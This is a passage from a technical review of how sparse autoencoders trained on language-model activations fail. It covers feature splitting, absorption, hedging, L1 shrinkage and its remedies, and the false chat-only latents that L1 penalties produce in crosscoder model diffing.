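Under these conditions, after a bounded number of training steps, each feature has at least one latent whose weights point almost exactly along it.

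The theorem covers "bias adaptation", a method that adjusts the latents' biases to control how often they fire, rather than an L1 penalty. The proof also keeps the biases fixed and the SAE's output very small so that the latents learn independently of each other, which makes the required width unrealistic. With three equally strong features per input and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, the bound requires thousands of latents per feature, while the simulations succeeded with no more than three. Chen, Sheen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the residual, so nothing pushes the others to learn it again.

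The limit on shared occurrences is harder to dismiss. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery collapsed as the largest overlap approached 1/√n, where n is the number of features, or about 6%. For 65,536 features, the formula gives 0.4%. Features of language easily exceed this limit. For example, every occurrence of "is the word *short*" is also an occurrence of "starts with S", an overlap of 100%.

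A companion theorem shows that, under similar conditions, the true features are identifiable except for their order, their scale and the possibility of replacing one feature with several finer ones. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries of trained SAEs meet conditions of this type.

### Splitting and composition

An L1 penalty favours finer features when atoms are plentiful. Because every atom has length 1, the L1 norm of a code can't be smaller than the length of the vector it reconstructs. A code that uses a single atom pointing in the input's direction reaches this minimum. With unlimited atoms, the dictionary with the lowest penalty would therefore have a separate atom for every direction in the data, and each code would have one nonzero entry. Dorrell studies this limit and also finds that a wide enough dictionary divides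 the data into individual rays.

Real SAEs are far from the limit, but they move towards it as they grow. The three base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues, for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text, were a single latent in a smaller SAE, an example of feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. The rest represented existing concepts more sparsely.

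A related effect, feature composition, merges independent features that happen to occur together. "Red" and "triangle" become "red triangle", the diagonal atom from the two-feature example. In one experiment, a second SAE trained on the atoms of the first split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

How strongly training favours such an atom depends on what else the atom could represent. With λ = 0.1 and features that are each active on 1% of inputs, giving an atom to a feature that has none lowers the average loss by about 0.004. Giving it to a pair of independent features that already have their own atoms lowers the loss by about 0.000005, some 750 times less. The SAE should therefore rarely merge independent features until it has atoms for nearly everything else, but merging features that often occur together becomes worthwhile much sooner.

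Splitting isn't always a problem for interpretation. An uppercase-L latent and a lowercase-L latent are both easy to understand, and together they cover "starts with L". But splitting can lead to wrong conclusions about the language model. A wide SAE may have no general base64 latent even if the model represents base64 as a single feature, because the sparsity objective would split that feature.

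### Why a parent latent falls silent

Absorption happens when one feature implies another. Suppose the child feature, "is the word *short*", implies the parent feature, "starts with S", and the two have perpendicular directions and strength 1. The parent can also occur without the child.

With one atom for each feature, the code for an input that contains both parent and child has an L1 norm of 2. If the child's atom instead points along the sum of the two directions, that atom alone can reconstruct the input with a coefficient of 1.41, and the parent latent outputs zero. The code for an input with only the parent still has an L1 norm of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct these inputs perfectly, so the error term doesn't prevent the change. A one-pass encoder can make this change by subtracting the child's direction from the parent's encoder row.

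In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs without the parent. If it sometimes did, the tilted atom would reconstruct it badly, because removing the parent's part would require a negative coefficient.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the loss. They add a fraction δ of the parent's direction to the child's atom and show that the L1 penalty on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Their proof overstates the reduction because it lets the atom grow longer. With atoms of length 1, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so training can keep lowering it by increasing δ until the parent latent no longer fires on these inputs.

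In their first experiment, they trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature (the child) occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, and the child's atom became a mixture of the two features. The other two latents were unaffected.

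Dorrell reaches the same conclusion from the optimality conditions for an L1-penalised dictionary with non-negative codes. One condition concerns two latents, A and B, with B's activations shifted to have mean zero and rescaled so that the lowest value is −1. Minus the cosine between the two atoms must lie within the range of values that B takes while A is off. If B fires only when A fires, B is always at −1 while A is off, so the cosine has to be 1 and the atoms have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only while another is active. After absorption, the parent and child latents no longer fire together, and the condition holds.

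Dorrell also measured these conditions in real SAEs. The SAEs met them on their training data but failed increasingly as the test data became less similar to it. The arrangement of latents thus depends partly on the text used to train the SAE, even for the same language model.

### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues needed a feature with a known correct answer, and in 2024 they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts asking for this letter, and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read it from the model's activations. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs identified the first letter as well as the probes did.

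One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe could detect the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" fired. This second latent's atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as the main latent does when it fires.

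The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters, far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent carried the first letter for that word and that the model relied on it.

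They then counted such cases automatically in hundreds of SAEs. They classed a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter fired, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The count is conservative because it misses words where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorption. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17, because the model has moved the spelling information to another token by then.

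These results establish that absorption occurs, but first letters may not be typical. Thousands of words start with each letter, and each word could get its own latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also disputes the parent-and-child description. Of the absorbing latents it examined, none lay inside its parent latent, and each accounted for only about 1% of the words that the parent missed. It describes absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. Absorption itself could partly explain this lack of containment, since a parent latent that doesn't fire on "short" no longer covers the inputs of the "short" latent. The toy models also suggest that absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still dropped to 0.67 of its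 normal strength on inputs with both.

A latent can also fail to activate for reasons other than absorption. The same work examined 327 Indonesian verbs for which the probe identified the first letter correctly but the parent latent did not activate. Another latent had absorbed the letter in only seven of them. In the other 320, the model itself represented the first letter weakly.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

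Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature and a child feature. The parent was active on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. The latent should ideally represent only the parent, but its atom also included the child's direction, at about a quarter of the parent's weight.

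The squared error alone causes this. Without biases, the best single direction is the one along which the inputs have the largest average squared length. For these frequencies, that direction is tilted 13 degrees from the parent toward the child, and its child component is 0.24 times its parent component. An atom along the parent would reconstruct most inputs perfectly but have a large error when the child is present. The tilted atom is slightly wrong on every input, but its average squared error is lower because squaring gives large errors more weight. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this effect hedging.

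An L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging when the features form a strict hierarchy, because mixing some of the child feature into the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire more often. If the features are only correlated, so that the child can also occur alone, the mixed latent fires on extra inputs and the penalty discourages the mixing. In that setting, a coefficient of 0.1 removed the hedging, but 0.001 did not. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty didn't help. With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both features correctly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases.

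For language models, the researchers had no true features to compare with, so they tested a prediction. If existing atoms contain part of a missing feature, they should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. The researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above the random level at 65,536. They also used SAEs on Llama-3.2-1B as a check. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for web page stylesheets was one for "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to stylesheets.

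### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can have enough latents but be allowed to use too few at once. *Sparse but Wrong* examines this with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents, L0, by keeping only the largest activations across a batch of inputs. The smallest experiment had five features, with two active on average. An SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five. With L0 = 1.8, the latents for four of the features each picked up some of the fifth, positively if their own feature tended to occur with it and negatively if it tended not to. This mixing did not happen when the features were uncorrelated.

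A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with L0 = 11 learned all 50. At L0 = 18 many latents were still correct, but at L0 = 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The L0 = 5 SAE still had a mean squared error of only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0. Researchers often rank SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would rank the mixed dictionary above the correct one.

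A proof for the simplest case shows what causes the pull. Two features of strength 1 occur together on 40% of inputs, the first occurs alone on another 40%, and only one latent can be active at a time. With atoms along the features, the reconstruction misses the second feature on 40% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first atom towards the second feature reduces this to 0.154. Absorption, with one atom for the first feature and another for the sum of both, reduces it to zero because the second feature never occurs alone.

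The general version of the proof covers any SAE of this kind whose inputs sometimes have more active features than it can use. It assumes the SAE has no biases, in which case the pull is always towards positive mixing, even for independent features. But in the experiments, the sign of the mixing followed the sign of the correlation, probably because the trained SAEs could put each feature's average into a bias, so only deviations from that average affected the atoms.

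Starting with L0 too high did less damage than starting with it too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11 during training, the SAE still learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The correct L0 is unknown for language models, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. If many atoms contain some of the same frequent feature, they should overlap more. The researchers measured this overlap by the average absolute cosine between atoms, which in the toy models was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and small probes that detect concepts from a few latents also worked best around 200. JumpReLU SAEs on one layer of Gemma behaved similarly at low L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed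 had an L0 below 100.

This is good reason to think that very sparse SAEs mix features, but the figure of 200 is less certain. The overlap curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out bad values, not for finding the best one. For random atoms, an L1 penalty can exactly identify at most roughly d/(2 ln m) active atoms, which is about 110 for an SAE of this size on Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. If about 200 features really are active at once, an L1 code might therefore include wrong atoms even with the correct dictionary.

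### Which failures are specific to L1?

Absorption is not specific to L1 penalties. It reduces the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41, but it also reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1, which frees a latent for something else when that number is limited. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in L1 SAEs, in a BatchTopK toy model and in TopK SAEs on Llama-3.2-1B. Most of their results come from the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU.

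*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) analyses an L0 penalty and uses "absorption" for a different outcome, where the children disappear into a shared parent direction. Suppose k children are active and each differs from the parent by a residual of size α. Using only the parent's atom adds a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of kα². Using the k child atoms adds a penalty of kλ and leaves no error. If the squared error has no factor of ½, the parent alone gives a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). For two children and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5. In SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, the gap between parent and child atoms for families of related words followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. An L0 penalty can therefore remove specific features, as well as stop general ones from firing on some inputs where they apply.

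Partial absorption is more specific to L1. When the parent's strength varied in the toy model, its latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, adding what the child's atom didn't cover. Reducing the latent's activation from 1 to 0.22 lowers an L1 penalty but not an L0 penalty, which counts weakly and strongly active latents equally. L1 can also favour an intermediate atom when the number of nonzeros stays the same, as it did for the input (3, 1) in the three-atom example.

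| Failure | Main cause | L1 SAEs | TopK-type and JumpReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Sparsity, with atoms to spare | Yes | Yes |
| Full absorption | Sparsity, with one feature implying another | Yes | Yes |
| Partial absorption | Charging for strength | Yes, in toy models | No direct reward from an L0 penalty |
| Hedging | Squared error, with too few latents | Yes | Yes, and more strongly in BatchTopK |
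| Mixing at low L0 | Squared error, with too few active latents | Not among the SAEs tested | Yes |

The fourth row is a point in L1's favour. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest that BatchTopK SAEs hedge more than L1 SAEs because they have no penalty that discourages mixing positively correlated features.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-developed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest might contain the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents, and the training loss adds up their errors.

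Suppose the parent latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child latent is not. If the parent latent is inactive on an input with both features, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. In an ordinary SAE the child's atom would compensate, but here it can do so only in the larger dictionaries.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on a tree of artificial features. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. They also followed a latent for female words across SAEs of different sizes, trained on a small language model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, it fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000, it no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

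On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less overlap between atoms than ordinary SAEs. They were also better at classifying concepts from a few latents and at erasing a chosen concept, and this performance generally held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train.

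Matryoshka SAEs also have a less visible problem, hedging, because their inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B they used five nested dictionaries and multiplied the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards. The resulting SAE beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, including probing with single latents, and absorption remained low. Larger weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

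A single weight can't balance absorption and hedging exactly for every feature. When the three children in the toy model had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, the best weight left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging with the most common one. Nesting also doesn't make the dictionary unique. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs, or runs with different sparsity levels, may not learn the same useful features.

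## How the L1 penalty shrinks the features it keeps

Even when a dictionary's atoms point in the right directions, an L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) define in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as "systematic underestimation of feature activations".

### One subtraction, two effects

When atoms are at right angles, the subtraction in soft thresholding causes both the zeros and the shrinkage. With λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 0.4 gets a coefficient of 0, and a feature of strength 3 gets 2.5, five sixths of its true value. Among the features that keep a nonzero coefficient, the weakest lose the largest share. A strength of 0.6 falls to 0.1, a sixth of its true value.

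Every convex penalty that produces zeros also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. A penalty sets an input of size λ to zero only if its slope just above zero is at least λ. A convex function's slope never falls as the coefficient grows, so the slope is at least λ for all larger coefficients, and each nonzero coefficient is at least λ smaller than its input. The L1 penalty's slope is exactly λ at every positive coefficient, so it has the smallest bias possible for a convex penalty that sets the same inputs to zero.

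Zheng, Fan and Lv (2016), in *High-Dimensional Thresholded Regression and Shrinkage Effect*, also trace the bias to convexity. They note that the bias can make important predictors harder to identify and distort the estimates of their effects. They instead study a penalty whose slope starts at λ and falls to zero when the coefficient reaches λ. The penalty doesn't shrink coefficients beyond that point, and when the atoms are at right angles the result is hard thresholding.

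### How much overlapping atoms lose

Write A for the set of active atoms, D_A for the matrix of those atoms and s for the signs of their coefficients. Tibshirani and Wasserman solve the lasso's optimality conditions for the active coefficients and get

z_A = (D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹(D_Aᵀx − λs).

Without the λ term, this is the least-squares fit on the same atoms. The penalty therefore subtracts

λ(D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹s.

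The matrix D_AᵀD_A contains the inner products between the active atoms. If these atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the matrix is the identity, and every active coefficient shrinks by λ.

When two atoms with cosine ρ are both active with positive coefficients, each coefficient shrinks by the same amount a, by symmetry. The residual is a times the sum of the atoms, plus a remainder orthogonal to both, so its inner product with either atom is a(1 + ρ). The optimality conditions require this to equal λ, so a = λ/(1 + ρ). Each coefficient therefore shrinks by 0.56λ when the cosine is 0.8 and by 5λ when it is −0.8.

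The second loss is so large because opposed atoms mostly cancel. Reducing both coefficients hardly changes the reconstruction, but it lowers the penalty as much as it would for any other pair. If both features have strength 1 and λ is 0.1, the coefficients are 0.94 for the similar atoms and 0.5 for the opposed ones. At λ = 0.2, they are 0.89 and 0.

When two atoms are active, both coefficients always shrink, but when three are active, one can grow. In one example, the first two atoms are at right angles and the third has a cosine of 0.6 with each. For true strengths of (1, 1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the lasso gives about (0.86, 0.86, 1.07), because the third atom takes over part of what the other two reconstruct. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that single coefficients can grow this way, but prove that the L1 norm of the whole code is always smaller than that of the least-squares fit. In this example,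 it falls from 3 to 2.79.

### Shrinkage in a trained SAE

In its February 2024 research update, Anthropic pointed to work by Wright and Sharkey as a promising way to undo shrinkage. They began with an SAE that has only one feature to learn. The feature has strength g and is active on a fraction p of inputs. The SAE has one atom of length 1, and its latent outputs a when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. They divided the squared error by the number of dimensions d, as many SAE implementations do, so the average loss is

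p[(a − g)²/d + λa].

The slope with respect to a is zero at

a = g − λd/2.

A feature with strength below λd/2 vanishes. The frequency p multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't affect the result. With this scaling, the same λ shrinks features more in a wider model.

Wright and Sharkey then trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions and six layers. They used λ = 0.002, for which the formula predicts that each feature's activation shrinks by about 0.51. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors, compared with 99.5% in the sixth.

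A short reconstruction doesn't prove that the penalty caused the shrinkage. A least-squares fit is also shorter than its target whenever it misses something, because its error is at right angles to the fit. Wright and Sharkey got better evidence by removing the penalty. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same inputs, gave each latent a scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder on reconstruction error alone. The reconstructions in the first five layers grew to between 92% and 98% of the original length.

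Retuning the decoder lowered the squared error by 8.8%, averaged over the layers. Replacing the language model's activations with the reconstructions raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and retuning the decoder removed 24% of that increase. Training only the scaling factors lowered the error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity. Retraining the encoder as well made far more latents fire, and the codes were no longer very sparse.

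Most of the error in these SAEs therefore remained after retuning. Some of it may have been shrinkage, because multiplying each latent by a single factor can't reverse a subtraction. If a latent's strengths of 1 and 3 both lose 0.5, they become 0.5 and 2.5. Restoring the first takes a factor of 2, and the second a factor of 1.2. The best single factor, 1.23, gives 0.62 and 3.08.

The one-feature formula correctly predicted how the correction would depend on a feature's strength. In layer 5, weaker latents needed larger correction factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the strength. The absolute increase was almost unrelated to strength, as expected if every feature loses the same amount.

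Contrary to the formula, latents that fired often needed larger factors than rare ones. Frequency and factor size had a correlation of 0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength. A model with one feature leaves out interference between features, whereas in the general formula a latent's loss depends on which other latents are active. This dependence could produce a frequency effect, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

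### Regression dilution

A latent's activation can also be lower than the feature's true strength without any penalty. Suppose its pre-activation is the true strength plus independent noise caused by other features. If the average squared strength is 1 and the average squared noise is 0.25, multiplying the pre-activation by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 minimises the squared error. Statisticians use the term regression dilution for the way noise in a regression's input lowers the fitted coefficient.

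Unlike shrinkage, dilution improves the reconstruction. In this example, the average squared error is 0.20 with a factor of 0.8 and 0.25 with a factor of 1. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't remove the dilution. Retuning the decoder doesn't either, because the noise is already in the code. Wright and Sharkey expected dilution to be worst for rare features, because a larger share of their latents' firings would be accidental.

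*Aligned Training* (2026) identifies an encoder fault separate from shrinkage, a mismatch between a latent's encoder row and its atom. In SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, a modified penalty designed to reduce shrinkage still left about 27% of latents dead. When the encoder rows were also trained to align with the atoms, almost no latents were dead.

### Refitting the strengths

A more direct test for shrinkage is to keep the latents that an SAE activates for each input and recalculate only their strengths. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this for a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network dropped ten features and represented the other 22. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on its activations, some with an L1 penalty and others with TopK, which doesn't penalise the size of activations. Both types had about four active latents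 per input.

Bal then froze the decoder and the choice of latents and, for 5,000 new inputs, searched for the non-negative strengths with the lowest squared error. In the L1 SAE, refitting removed 91.2% of the error and raised the strengths by 22.5% on average. In the TopK SAE, it removed 64.8% of the error but lowered the strengths by only 0.05% on average.

The change in strength is clearer evidence of shrinkage than the drop in error. Refitting four coefficients in eight dimensions can remove about half of an error that points in a random direction, so a large drop doesn't require a systematic bias. The TopK result shows this, because some of its strengths were too high and others too low, and these errors averaged out. In a language model, the active atoms span a much smaller share of the dimensions, so refitting would probably remove a smaller share of the error.

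Bal's results also suggest that the L1 SAE selected useful latents for reconstruction. Before refitting, the average error was 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the measured improvements apply to these averages, refitting would reduce the errors to about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. But the L1 SAE recovered fewer of the true features, with a closely matching atom for 77% of the 22, compared with all of them for TopK.

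### What the bias spoils

Subtracting a constant distorts ratios. If two features have strengths of 3 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from each makes the first look five times as strong as the second, rather than three. When atoms overlap, the bias can even reverse which feature looks stronger. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 that occurs with an equally strong, opposed feature is estimated at 0.5, while an isolated feature of strength 0.8 is estimated at 0.7.

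Shrinkage also affects detectors that raise an alarm when a latent's activation passes a threshold. The amount of shrinkage depends on which other features are active, so lowering the threshold by a fixed amount doesn't reliably correct for it. At λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 has an activation of 0.9 alone, 0.94 next to an equally strong feature with a cosine of 0.8, and 0.5 next to one with a cosine of −0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would detect the feature in the first two cases and miss it in the last. Features too weak to fire would be missed even if the shrinkage were constant and the threshold were lowered to match.

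Researchers often test an SAE by running the language model on its reconstructions, as in the Pythia experiment. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists worse scores on this test as one harmful effect of shrinkage, since feature strengths that are too low distort the activations that later layers receive. Anthropic also came to believe that shrinkage was part of the reason its SAEs preserved less of the language model's performance than it had hoped.

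### How L1 made shared features look unique to one model

The best-documented case of shrinkage leading to a wrong conclusion comes from comparing a chat model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for this called a crosscoder, which reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single code. Each latent has two atoms, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a latent's base-model atom has length zero, the latent appears to represent something that exists only in the chat model.

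The penalty for each latent is its activation times the sum of the two atoms' lengths. Lindsey and colleagues chose this sum over the length of both atoms joined into one vector, partly because the sum helps to find features specific to one model. For atoms of lengths a and b, the sum a + b is the L1 norm of the two lengths, and the joined vector's length, √(a² + b²), is their L2 norm. At b = 0, the sum has a slope of 1 in b, while the L2 norm has a slope of 0 if a is positive. Only the sum can therefore hold an atom's length at exactly zero when using the atom would improve the reconstruction.

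Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. The base-only and chat-only groups each had between four and five thousand latents. Some of these were striking, but most were hard to interpret.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the penalty can create chat-only latents in two ways. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ is 0.5. The penalty subtracts up to 0.5 from each, which leaves 0.5 in the chat model and exactly 0 in the base model, so the concept looks unique to the chat model.

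The other is latent decoupling. A concept that both models represent could have one shared latent, or a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together. Both arrangements give the same reconstruction and the same sum of atom lengths, so their L1 penalty is the same. If each model also uses the concept in some contexts where the other doesn't, the base-only and chat-only latents cover every case, while an arrangement with a shared latent needs three latents. A limit on the number of active latents would favour the shared latent, because it counts as one instead of two.

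Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, inspired by Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors, to find latents that only appear to be specific to the chat model. The method finds the factor that best scales a latent's contribution to the chat model to fit the base model's activations, then divides it by the best factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the method to the base model's reconstruction error reveals complete shrinkage, because the error still contains the missing concept. Applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling, because other latents have rebuilt the concept there.

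They trained two crosscoders, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per input. They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if it looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model but has a scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | False latents, L1 | False latents, BatchTopK |
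|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, medical | 235 of 246 (96%) | No exclusive latents |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98%) | No exclusive latents |

The BatchTopK crosscoders for the medical and reasoning models had no exclusive latents, so they could not have any false ones. For Gemma's chat model, however, BatchTopK found more of the real differences than L1 did. Among the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model in each crosscoder, 301 had a ratio below 0.2 with BatchTopK and 13 with L1.

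Latent scaling is the researchers' own measure, so they also ran a causal test. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output. With all latents included, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models as well as the BatchTopK one had.

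The labels based on atom lengths were unreliable in the L1 crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more specific did no better than the other. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The false chat-only latents were also the hardest to interpret, while BatchTopK's chat-only latents included recognisable ones for refusals and for false statements by the user.

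In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give another reason why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In their crosscoders, these latents fired about ten times as frequently as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to cover more to be worth including. In a toy model with 700 true features and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more frequently than shared ones. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

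The two explanations are compatible, since competition for latents can make real exclusive latents messy and the L1 penalty can add false ones. Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive latents often fired more frequently in both of their crosscoders, so BatchTopK doesn't remove the competition. It therefore favours shared latents, and may miss small differences between models. Over full responses, the crosscoders' reconstruction errors contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the reconstructions did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports better results from an SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. The SAE closed 88% of the gap in behaviour, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder.

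Researchers have since moved away from L1. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) both use BatchTopK instead and cite these artefacts as the reason.

### When shrinkage does little harm

If every activation of a latent shrinks by the same amount, the order of its activations doesn't change. Its top examples stay the same, so someone who labels latents by reading those examples would reach the same conclusions. The bias also doesn't change which latents are active, except that features weaker than λ are missing.

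Subtracting λ from each active feature changes the activation vector's direction as well as its length, because weak features lose a larger share of their value. Shrinking the whole vector by a constant factor would do limited harm, because transformers normally rescale the vector before each layer reads it. It would still matter somewhat in the residual stream, because later layers would add outputs of normal size to a vector that is too short.

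With noisy data, some shrinkage can improve the estimates. Zheng and colleagues show that adding a ridge penalty after hard thresholding can reduce the expected error. Tibshirani and Wasserman warn that subset selection may suffer because it doesn't shrink, and cite work in which subset selection performs poorly unless the signal is much stronger than the noise. In an SAE, however, researchers choose λ to get a sparse code, and the resulting shrinkage needn't be the right amount for the noise.

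Penalising size can also help an SAE learn more consistent atoms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how TopK SAEs represent the direction in which activations vary most. An SAE can use one atom along that direction, or several atoms at an angle to it whose components in other directions cancel. The TopK constraint allows either, as long as the number of active atoms stays within its limit. An L1 penalty favours the single atom because it gives a smaller L1 norm. When the researchers added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, separate training runs produced more similar sets of important latents.

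Anthropic's attempt to remove shrinkage in early 2024 also had an unexpected drawback. It replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which has the same slope near zero but flattens out for strong activations. The new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. One theory was that L1 prevents such latents by penalising strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty should also eliminate them, but they remained when Anthropic raised the penalty.

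## Remedies that separate choosing a feature from measuring it

Soft thresholding uses the same λ to set small coefficients to zero and to shrink the rest. Every convex penalty that produces zeros also causes this shrinkage, so a remedy requires either a second step or a nonconvex penalty. Statisticians had developed both kinds of remedy before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models, and the SAE designs of 2024 closely resemble them.

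### Refitting, reweighting and flattening

The simplest remedy is to run the lasso, note which coefficients are nonzero, and refit those by least squares without the penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the dictionary-learning algorithm k-SVD (2006) and the relaxed lasso (2007).

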